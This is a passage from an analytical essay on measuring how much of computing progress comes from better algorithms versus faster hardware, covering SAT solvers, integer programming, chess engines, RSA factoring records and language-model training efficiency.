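The total gain is 195 − 73 = 122 instances. The solver's share of that gain depends on whether the solver or the machine changes first, and both ways of calculating it are correct. If the solver changes first, it adds 33 instances on the old machine, or 27% of the gain. If the machine changes first, the solver then adds 102 instances, or 84%.

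A common remedy is to average over the orders, which credits the solvers with 67.5 instances, or 55% of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did the same in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, averaging over all six orders of three factors (compute, data and algorithms). Game theorists call the result a Shapley value. With two factors, the solvers' average contribution exceeds the machine's by exactly C − B, here 106 − 93 = 13, so one can tell which factor mattered more by comparing B and C, without measuring A or D.

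A new solver alone adds 33 instances, and a new machine alone adds 20. The other 69, more than half of the total gain, appear only when both change. Averaging divides this interaction equally between the solver and the machine, so the average doesn't show how much of the gain depends on changing both.

Part of the interaction comes from counting solved instances under a time limit. Suppose an instance takes 60,000 seconds with the old solver on the old machine, and the new solver and the new machine each cut the running time by a factor of 20. Either change alone reduces the time to 3,000 seconds, which is still over the 900-second limit, but both together reduce it to 150 seconds. The instance is therefore added to the count only after the second change, whichever that is, even though each change cuts the running time by the same factor in either order.

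Tuning to new hardware probably adds to the interaction between program and machine. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, yet on the 1999 machine it solved 77 instances, 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's data structures, search policy and strong tuning for modern hardware all contributed.

Some older methods also gain very little from faster hardware. Grasp solved 73 instances on the old machine and 76 on the new one, which was twenty years newer. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. Knuth's plain backtracking solver solved 6 instances on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. Tuning can hardly explain that difference. Older methods don't always gain so little, though. With a program that simplified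 the formulas beforehand, the backtracking solver went from 4 to 45.

The split also depends on how one represents each generation of solvers:

| Result used for each team | A | B | C | D | Solvers' share if changed first | If changed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best solver in each cell | 73 | 93 | 106 | 195 | 27% | 84% | 55% |
| Mean of the three solvers | 53 | 80 | 94 | 191 | 30% | 80% | 55% |
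| Instances solved by any of the three | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Grasp and MapleSat19 only | 73 | 76 | 77 | 195 | 3% | 98% | 50% |

The averages barely change, while the figures for the two orders range from 3% to 98%. Fichte and colleagues concluded that solvers mattered at least as much as hardware, and the averages support that for this set of problems. But the experiment didn't use everything the new machine offered. The 512 MB memory limit matched computers of around 2002, though doubling it for some solvers made very little difference. The comparison also excluded solvers that use several processors at once. In this split, "machine" therefore mostly means the speed of a single processor core.

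### Integer programming and the effect of time limits

Linear programming finds the best values of many quantities, such as the output of each factory, subject to constraints on sums of those quantities. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to open, which makes the problem much harder. Since the 1960s, companies have paid for software that solves such problems, so there is a long series of programs with known dates to test.

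*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes one large test of this kind. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,892 real problems, using identical machines and a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. The versions ranged from the first with integer programming, in 1991, to the one current in 2007. Multiplying the average speedups from each version to the next gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. Gurobi, a newer solver that started out roughly as fast as the last of these versions, had become 16.2 times faster by 2012.

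The largest single improvement, a factor of about 10, came in 1998. According to Bixby, researchers had published most of the ideas behind it over the previous thirty years, but commercial programs had used almost none of them. So a test of programs shows when someone added a method to the software, which may be decades after its invention.

All of Bixby's integer tests ran on new machines, so they fill only the right-hand column of the grid. For linear programs, Bixby reports that algorithms became 3,300 times faster and machines 1,600 times faster between 1988 and 2004.

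The factor of 29,000 depends heavily on how one counts unfinished runs. When an experimenter stops a run at a time limit, we know only that it needed longer. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Bixby counted each such run as 30,000 seconds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this favors the early versions, which hit the limit more often, and so makes the estimate of progress conservative.

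Multiplying the steps can have the opposite effect, however. Suppose that three versions of a solver try two problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Version | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 seconds | unfinished |
| Second | 1 second | unfinished |
| Third | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Bixby left a problem out of a comparison if neither version solved it, so only problem 1 counts in the first step, and the speedup is 100. In the second step, problem 1 gains nothing and problem 2 counts as 100 times faster, so the geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 1,000. Comparing the first version directly with the third gives 100 for each problem, so the mean is 100. The figure of 1,000 is right if problem 2 also became 100 times faster in the first step, where the gain went unmeasured because neither version solved it. If problem 2 gained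 less than that, 1,000 may be too high.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi directly compared the same first and last versions of CPLEX on a similar collection of problems and found an average speedup of 67.9. Bixby's figure of 29,000 is over 400 times larger. The old version finished only 15.0% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, against 67.1% for the new one, so most of the speedup ratios probably come from unfinished runs and are too small. The true average may be far above 68, but the data aren't enough to confirm 29,000.

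Koch and colleagues also ran their own test, which measured hardware progress as well as software progress. They could test only three of the four combinations of program and machine, because new solvers would not run on the old 32-bit machine. (Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly describe the study as including new solvers on old hardware.) To measure hardware progress, they ran one old program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop computer. Over 33 linear problems, the new machine was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47. To measure software progress, they ran old and new solvers on the new machine and compared the fastest from each era on each problem. On problems that both eras could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for integer programming.

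With a hardware speedup of about 20, the combined speedups are 180 for linear programming and 1,000 for integer programming. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, so each gain's share is the same whichever is counted first. Software supplied about 42% of the progress in linear programming and 57% in integer programming. This split is valid only if the new solvers would also have been 9 and 50 times faster on the old machine, and there is no result for that combination. It's doubtful that they would have been. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight cores, which the old integer solvers could not do, so part of the factor of 50 is due to hardware.

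They also demonstrated what censoring can do to a result. On the 240 problems of a standard collection, they calculated the speedup under several rules:

| Time limit | An unfinished run counts as | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | the limit | 37 |
| 24 hours | the limit | 335 |
| 1 hour | 10 times the limit | 226 |
| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647 |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125 |

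Koch and colleagues therefore reported both the factor of 50 on problems that both eras solved and the number of problems that only the new solvers could handle. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a full day on the modern machine, while the new solvers needed a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Reporting both results is more honest than giving a single speedup, but the factor of 50 still understates progress because it leaves out the problems on which solvers improved most. Developers had also tuned their solvers to these public collections, which biases the results in the opposite direction.

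Extra speed alone would have helped the old solvers very little. Across all the collections, only 14 problems took them more than two hours but less than 24, so even a machine twelve times faster would have brought few more problems within a two-hour limit. Grasp's three extra instances fit the same pattern. Newer integer solvers, however, may gain less from extra processor cores than older ones do, because they try to shrink the search, while extra cores mainly help by exploring more of it at once.

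Some published speedups imply running times far longer than anyone could have tested. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a software factor of 780,000 by a hardware factor of 570,000 to get a speedup of about 450 billion since the early 1990s. With that speedup, a problem that takes one second today would have taken about 14,000 years then. In another well-known example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. A council of scientific advisers to the US president cited this example in 2010 as evidence that algorithms had improved far faster than processors. Sherry and Thompson object in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* that one case study can't support such a broad conclusion.

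*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from better programs and machines in integer programming at three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, a range based partly on Koch and colleagues. It also notes that solvers now make better use of graphics processors for linear programs, which none of the leading solvers did in 2020. A solver that depends on a graphics processor can't run on a machine from 2001, so the missing test, a new program on an old machine, is becoming harder to carry out.

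### Chess engines

For chess, one can look for a statistical relationship between computing power and ratings instead of running experiments. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) follows programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which at that rate is worth about 34 points, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Taken at face value, this means that better programs contributed fewer than 4 points a year.

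Tests on equal hardware contradict this. In 2010 Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, compared versions of it spanning 15 years on the same machine. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) reports a gain of 360 points, or 24 a year. The statistical analysis can easily miss such a gain because programs and machines improved together.

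Hyatt compared the 360 points from software with the roughly 800 points estimated by a rule of thumb for a machine 1,000 times faster, so software supplied a little under a third of the total. But Crafty was no longer the strongest program. Rybka 4 was rated about 300 points higher, and adding those points to software's gain raises its share to 45%.

Other estimates are similar. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, a 2022 study by Adamczewski compared engines at a fixed clock speed and found hardware about twice as important as software. Grace attributed about half of a long-run gain of 50 points a year to hardware, and called the evidence very noisy. Some of that evidence came from an accidental experiment in 2008, when the Swedish rating list moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by an average of 120 points.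 After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed.

Software may have contributed more than hardware to the progress of more recent engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Computers became about 8 times faster over that period, and giving the old version 8 times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play each other and differences come out larger. The post concludes that compute explains 30–50% of the progress. But both gaps appear to compare the versions on equal hardware, so they include only the software gain. Adding the 189 points to each gap reduces hardware's share of the total to between 23%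 and 33%.

The same post gives a result that doesn't depend on the rating scale. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, so software improvements were equivalent to a 32-fold speedup, while hardware gave an 8-fold speedup. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software contributed about 63% of the doublings.

Hardware's share also depends on the starting point, because extra speed helps an engine less when it is already fast. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeatedly halved Stockfish 8's compute and measured the loss in rating. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered the rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500, lowered it by 335. Home computers of the 1990s were much nearer the slow end of this range, so doubling their speed helped far more. The measurement is rough for old machines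 because the experimenter did not adapt the program to them, and doing so might have made it a few times faster.

In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a full crossed test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. It would measure a new engine's advantage over an old one twice, once with modern compute and once with the compute of the older period. If programmers have mainly been adapting engines to bigger computers, that advantage should be smaller with the older compute. Christiano also raised a difficulty that the SAT test doesn't have. A modern engine may come with opening books, endgame tables or learned rules of thumb produced on large computers, so it benefits from new hardware even on an old machine.

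Joe Dog Software's *Is Hardware Outpacing Software Or Is It The Other Way Around?* describes an informal match in which Komodo 8, a leading 2014 chess engine running on a smartphone, beat a top 2006 engine 5–1, even though the older engine ran on a desktop 50 times faster. The match gives only a rough idea of how new programs would do on old machines, because six games are a small sample and a 2014 phone had far more memory than 1980s computers.

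Memory is the main obstacle to going further back. In October 2025, mclane was still proposing a test of this kind in the forum discussion *The future of computer chess*. The task was to write a modern program that beats the Mephisto Nigel Short, an old dedicated chess computer, while running on a 5 MHz chip with 64 KB of permanent storage and 8 KB of working memory. If a modern engine needs more memory than that, slowing it to 5 MHz is not enough to show that its advantage comes from better methods.

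## Correcting records that were set without a time limit

To factor a number is to find the primes that multiply to give it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on it. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge, and people have set records on it ever since. (The names are confusing. As *New RSA number factored* points out, some count decimal digits and others count bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260.)

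The challenge had no time limit, and rerunning old and new programs at record size would take thousands of years of processor time. Any correction therefore has to start from the compute each team reported.

Grace found in 2013 that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, while the processor time used to set the records had risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990. Grace wanted to know "how the feasible number of digits has grown in fixed time", but had no straightforward way to measure this.

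Grace suggested that the records might already come close to a fixed calendar time. The processor times came from Scott Contini's *General Purpose Factoring Records*, which gives the early ones in MIPS-years and later ones in years on a 1 GHz Pentium. A MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at one million instructions per second. Both units measure compute, so a faster machine does the same number of units in less calendar time. A ten-thousandfold rise in compute over 19 years is a doubling every 17 months, close to the popular version of Moore's law. If machines sped up at that rate, calendar time may have stayed roughly constant.

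Calendar time depends partly on how many machines a team can find. According to the French laboratory LORIA, factoring RSA-129 took about 5,000 MIPS-years, which 600 volunteers supplied between August 1993 and April 1994. With twice as many volunteers, the same work would have taken about four months.

Grace also suggested working out how fast the required compute should grow with the number of digits, and measuring progress against that expectation. She thought a reasonable expectation would be hard to find. The best candidate is the running-time formula of the method that has set the records since 1996.

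### The running time of the number field sieve

The general number field sieve looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to factor. If N is 91, then 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. So 91 divides 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13, and those are the factors.

For a large N, the program builds such squares from many smaller pieces. It searches for pairs of integers that yield two numbers, each a product of small primes. This search, called sieving, takes most of the compute. The program then solves a system of equations to find which pieces to multiply together so that every prime appears an even number of times. In *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) collected 8.9 billion pieces for RSA-240 and ended up with a system of 282 million rows.

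They give the running time as

T(N) = exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) × (1 + o(1))]

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N. It is about 2.3 times the number of digits in N, so it measures the problem size. ln ln N grows only from 5.6 at 116 digits to 6.3 at 232. The constant (64/9)^(1/3), about 1.92, is specific to this method.

The powers 1/3 and 2/3 matter most. With powers of 1 and 0, each extra digit would multiply the work by the same factor, as each extra disk does in the Tower of Hanoi. With powers of 0 and 1, the work would grow only as a power of the number of digits. The number field sieve lies in between, so doubling the compute adds more digits as the numbers get longer, from a little under five at 120 digits to about seven at 250.

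The last part, o(1), is an error that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Nobody knows how large it is for the numbers people factor in practice. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, calls it dangerous to set this error to zero and does not trust extrapolations far beyond 1,024 bits. It's safer to use the formula only to estimate how many times harder one size is than another, since part of the error should cancel in the ratio.

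RSA-240 and RSA-250 allow a check on such a ratio, because the same team factored both with the same software and similar settings. Schneier on Security's *RSA-240 Factored* (2019) and *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reproduce the announcements, which give totals of 900 and 2,700 core-years for sieving and equation-solving on the same reference processor. (A core-year is one processor core working for a year.) The work tripled, whereas the formula without its error term gives a factor of 2.7. This discrepancy is tolerable over ten digits but could build up over a hundred.

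The formula also rests on unproven assumptions about how often suitable numbers occur. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's AI system Cogentic proved in November 2026 that an algorithm can factor any whole number in time of this general form. The previous best proven result, from 1992, had exponents of 1/2. The new proof doesn't make factoring faster in practice.

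### Subtracting the extra compute

Contini's list starts with a 116-digit number, which took 275 MIPS-years of sieving in 1990. The exponent in the formula is 39.0 at 116 digits. Ten thousand times as much compute adds ln 10,000, or 9.2, which raises the exponent to 48.2. That corresponds to about 186 digits, so the extra compute allows a number about 70 digits longer.

The actual gain was larger. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* dates the factoring of RSA-768, which has 232 digits, to December 2009. (Grace gave the record as 222 digits.) RSA-768 has 116 more digits than the 1990 record, and the extra compute doesn't account for 46 of them.

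This calculation treats the number field sieve as the method throughout, but the 1990 record used an older one, the quadratic sieve. Its running time grows roughly as exp[√(ln N × ln ln N)]. With both formulas, one can estimate the missing half of the crossed experiment:

| | Compute used in 1990 | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic sieve, as in 1990 | 116 digits (actual) | about 167 digits |
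| Number field sieve, as in 2009 | about 151 digits | 232 digits (actual) |

Compute therefore contributed 51 digits with the old method or 81 with the new one, and the change of method contributed the remaining 65 or 35. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributed 66 of the 116 digits, a little over half. The change of method looks larger when expressed as an equivalent speedup. The quadratic sieve would have needed about 240 million times its 1990 compute to reach 232 digits. The record used 10,000 times that 1990 compute, so the new method reduced the compute needed at that size by a factor of about 24,000.

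These estimates are rough. The quadratic sieve's formula predicts a 12-fold rise in work from 116 digits to RSA-129, but the reported rise was 18-fold, so 167 digits is probably too high an estimate for that method. The number field sieve's formula may also underestimate how fast the work grows. If its exponent is too small by the same proportion as between RSA-240 and RSA-250, the original 70 digits become about 63.

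The compute figure also has errors. Grace converted one GHz-year into 1,000 MIPS-years because that was simple and about the right size, and warned that the units aren't directly comparable. If the true figure is 2,000 MIPS-years, the later records used twice as much compute as the calculation assumes, and the extra compute accounts for another six digits. Contini's times also cover only sieving.

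So the remainder can't all be credited to better mathematics. It includes gains from the number field sieve, better settings and better code, but also any error in the units or the formula. Some of it is certainly real improvement, because the team that factored RSA-130 with the number field sieve in 1996 needed only a fraction of the computer time that RSA-129 had taken, although RSA-130 is the longer number.

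### From RSA-768 to RSA-250

After 2009 the records slowed down sharply:

| Number | Digits | Completed | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | about 1,500 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | 900 to 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | 2,700 to 2,900 core-years |

The lower figures for RSA-240 and RSA-250 come from the announcements, and the higher ones from Thomé. For RSA-240, most of the difference comes from rounding and the 76 core-years spent choosing good polynomials before sieving.

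RSA-240 should have needed 2.2 times as much work as RSA-768, but it took a third fewer core-years. Better methods can't account for all of this more than threefold gain, because a core in 2019 was faster than a core in 2009. Boudot and colleagues say that the comparison would have "very limited meaning".

Boudot and colleagues made a better comparison using discrete logarithms, a related problem solved with almost the same method. Another team had set the 768-bit record in 2016, with about 4,000 core-years of sieving. Boudot and colleagues ran their own program on identical processors and estimated from test runs that sieving for a 795-bit problem would have taken about 3,100 core-years, roughly a quarter less. By the formula, the larger problem is 2.25 times as hard, so the new program was about 2.9 times as fast on the same hardware. They credit careful settings and some old ideas that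 nobody had fully exploited, so the method improved without a new algorithm.

Thomé concludes that "progress is not about Moore's law". That fairly describes the three years between those two computations, but it would be a poor description of 1990 to 2009.

### The two records of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.5 GPU-years, according to kjfriedo's summary of Lu's write-up, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sieving took 3,813 GPU-days, choosing polynomials took 643, and solving the equations took 467. The main computation lasted about two weeks, so it used about 350 GPUs at a time on average.

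Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, the free program used to factor RSA-240 and RSA-250, which ran the demanding steps on GPUs. Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs.

Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* quotes Thomé's estimate that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be some 8,000 core-years. By that estimate, each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores. That figure combines a faster chip with a better program, and the reported totals aren't enough to work out how much of the gain came from progress in method.

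Computing budgets can be compared in money, but then cheaper computing also counts as progress. Lu estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known software. If so, the sieving for RSA-260 cost roughly a third of what the sieving for RSA-250 would have cost with that software. By the formula, a tenfold saving would add about 24 digits, but the record rose by only ten. The raw record understates progress here because Lu used most of the saving to spend less.

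Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had used Claude to factor the 270-digit number RSA-896. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of about 1,100 GPUs. Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and managed low-priority jobs that filled idle time on up to 2,048 of them.

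Claude's contribution was engineering. Weis said that the work did not meaningfully speed up the number field sieve, and the figures are consistent with this. RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260 according to the formula, and it took 2.2 times as many GPU-years. A different model of GPU could easily explain the gap. Weis therefore got the extra ten digits almost entirely by using more compute, which Claude's work had enabled the software to use. Claude probably also saved a good deal of programming time, but measures of compute and algorithmic progress don't include that.

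RSA-896 was still the public record on 1 December, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The record has grown by 38 digits in the just under 17 years since RSA-768, or 2.3 digits a year. At Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year, it would have passed 320 digits.

Weis also warned that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to anyone with a data centre full of GPUs. The formula supports this, since it puts the work for a number of that size at about 30 times that of RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which 2,048 GPUs running full time would finish in a little over five months. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor such keys.

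### What a record has to report

Cost in money is a poor substitute for compute because the same computation can have different prices. Lu put the cost of factoring RSA-260 at about $400,000 at market prices, but said it ran on spare capacity at no marginal cost. A commenter on Hacker News objected that a busy processor draws more power than an idle one, so somebody pays for the extra electricity.

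A correction needs the following:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact problem size | The growth formula needs it |
| Compute for each step, on a named processor | Core-years and GPU-years differ between chips |
| Number of processors and elapsed time | They separate a longer run from a larger fleet |
| Method, software version and settings | Someone else can then rerun the program on other hardware |
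| Preparation and failed attempts | Otherwise a lucky or well-rehearsed run looks cheap |
| Compute used by the same program at a smaller size | It tests the growth formula |

For the 2026 records, preparation would include the compute that Devin and Claude used while they worked on the code.

Many historical records fall short of this. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* draws on two main lists. Wikipedia's list gives digits, dates and cash prizes, which don't help correct for compute. Contini's list adds the solution time and the algorithm, which is just enough for the rough calculation above. The RSA-240 record is the most nearly complete, since Boudot and colleagues timed each step on a named processor and published what others need to repeat the work.

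With that much information, one could answer Grace's question without another record attempt. Sieving consists of many independent tasks, so a short sample gives a good estimate of the full running time. For RSA-240, Boudot and colleagues used samples to predict the size of the final system of equations to within 17%, months before they had the real one. One could take the best program from each period, run samples at several sizes on one processor, and estimate the largest number that each program could factor in, say, 1,000 core-years. For the 2019 version of CADO-NFS on its reference processor, that number has about 240 digits.

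## Separating compute from better methods in model training

Researchers have a formula for how fast the work of factoring should grow with the number of digits, but they can't calculate how many operations it should take to train a model that passes a given exam. They have to estimate the relation between compute and performance from existing models.

Researchers usually express the result as *effective compute*, the amount of training compute that a reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and methods three times as efficient as the reference, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is the equivalent speedup, counted in operations instead of machine speed. Effective compute grows with better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts the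 combined growth at about 10× a year. There are records of hardware and spending, but researchers have to infer the gain from algorithms, and their estimates range from less than 2× to 60× a year.

### The compute needed to reach a fixed score

The simplest procedure is to choose a score and find, for each year, the training run that reached it with the least compute. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* for ImageNet, a test in which a program labels photographs. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images.

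Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images, and the number of passes through the data. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes, and each pass used half as much compute. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, made 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass used more than two and a half times as much compute, so its total was only 4.3 times lower.

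The measured gain depends heavily on the target accuracy. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 78.8%, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how large a correction the network makes at each step. This small change, which can be considered a better method, often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They applied it to every network except AlexNet.

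Measuring progress at a fixed score also captures only the drop in compute needed for an ability that models already had. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the compute reductions they had measured.

### A scaling law with a date in it

Models from different years rarely have the same score, so a comparison at a fixed score discards most of the data. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one curve to many vision models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result that the compute needed for a given score halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

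Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model by its *loss*, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. Earlier research had found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and of the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues let both parts of the loss fall with the date as well:

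L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−pt) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−qt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the time in years since a reference date. One term of the sum is the error due to the model's limited size, and the other is the error due to limited training data. A and B depend on the test text. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the errors shrink as models and datasets grow, while p and q describe how quickly they shrink each year when N and D stay the same.

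A year of progress therefore reduces the size error as much as multiplying N by e^(p/α) would, and the data error as much as multiplying D by e^(q/β) would. Training takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked each on models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400×, while 14.3 months gives 190× and 4.5 months gives 17 million×. The often-quoted 22,000× for 2014 to 2023 comes from pooling the ten best versions, which have a slightly shorter median halving time.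 The data include no model trained with 22,000 times less compute than an equally good older one.

Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also averaged each cause's contribution over the possible orders in which the causes could have changed, as in the split between SAT solvers and machines. By that measure, methods account for about 25% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-2 in 2019, but only 7% of the improvement from an early *transformer* (the design behind nearly all current language models) in 2018 to GPT-3. The share probably fell because spending on compute rose sharply.

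### Two causes that grow together

Compute budgets grew as methods improved, so few models combine new methods with little compute or old methods with a lot. Separating the equation's exponents from its yearly trends requires such models.

The forecasting model of Whitfill and colleagues shows how serious this is. With C for training compute, A for the efficiency of the methods and γ for how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, AC, it becomes

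growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year. Suppose compute grows 3.9× a year, close to the historical trend, which is 1.36 on the same scale. With both trends fixed, γ can still take many values:

| γ | Implied yearly gain from methods |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13× |
| 0.454 | 3.5× |
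| 0.60 | 1.9× |
| 0.87 | none |

Every row fits the two trends perfectly. Another ten years of steady growth wouldn't help either, since the same four rows would still fit.

Comparing models that share their methods but differ in compute isolates the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. A single slope fitted both reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The fit gives γ = 0.454, which implies a gain from methods of about 3.5× a year, with an interval from 1.9× to 37×. They inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and they advise caution about applying the slope to other models because they studied only two families.

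*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) applies a similar check to the equation with a date in it. The estimated rate of progress is the ratio q/β, in the notation above, so any error in β carries over to it. The fitted exponent for data, about 0.04, is far smaller than the exponent from controlled experiments that vary only the data. If the experiments are right, the fit overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. One would expect the opposite error, because companies with the largest datasets probably also have the best methods. The fit would then attribute to data some of the gains from methods and understate progress in methods.

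Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and it can hardly apply to the whole result. The factor divides a yearly growth rate, so it would reduce a 22,000× gain to about 3×. Experiments with very small models already show a larger gain.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on old collections of text is a poor measure of what people want from a model. Benchmarks are better, but few stay useful for long enough to compare models released many years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assumes that each model has a single capability level and each benchmark a single difficulty level. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to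 the hard ones. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

The capability C of a model then depends on its training compute F and on a term b for the quality of its methods:

C = k·log F + b

The logarithm is natural, so doubling the compute adds 0.69k. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. As with γ, the long-run trends can't determine k, so Ho and colleagues took it from three Llama families whose members share a training recipe:

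| Family used to find k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

With the average k of 0.168, b rises by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. This is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year in total, so better methods account for a little over half of the gain. Selecting the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, raises the estimate to 9× a year. Much of the uncertainty comes from the odd value for Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues were suspicious of but found no strong reason to exclude.

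A more basic problem is that b absorbs every cause of a better score except training compute. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which use many more tokens on each question. Some of the rise in b therefore comes from greater inference compute, which the equation leaves out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though the models cost substantially more to use.

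The equation also assumes that k never changes, which means a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a large one. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

### Retraining with old and new methods

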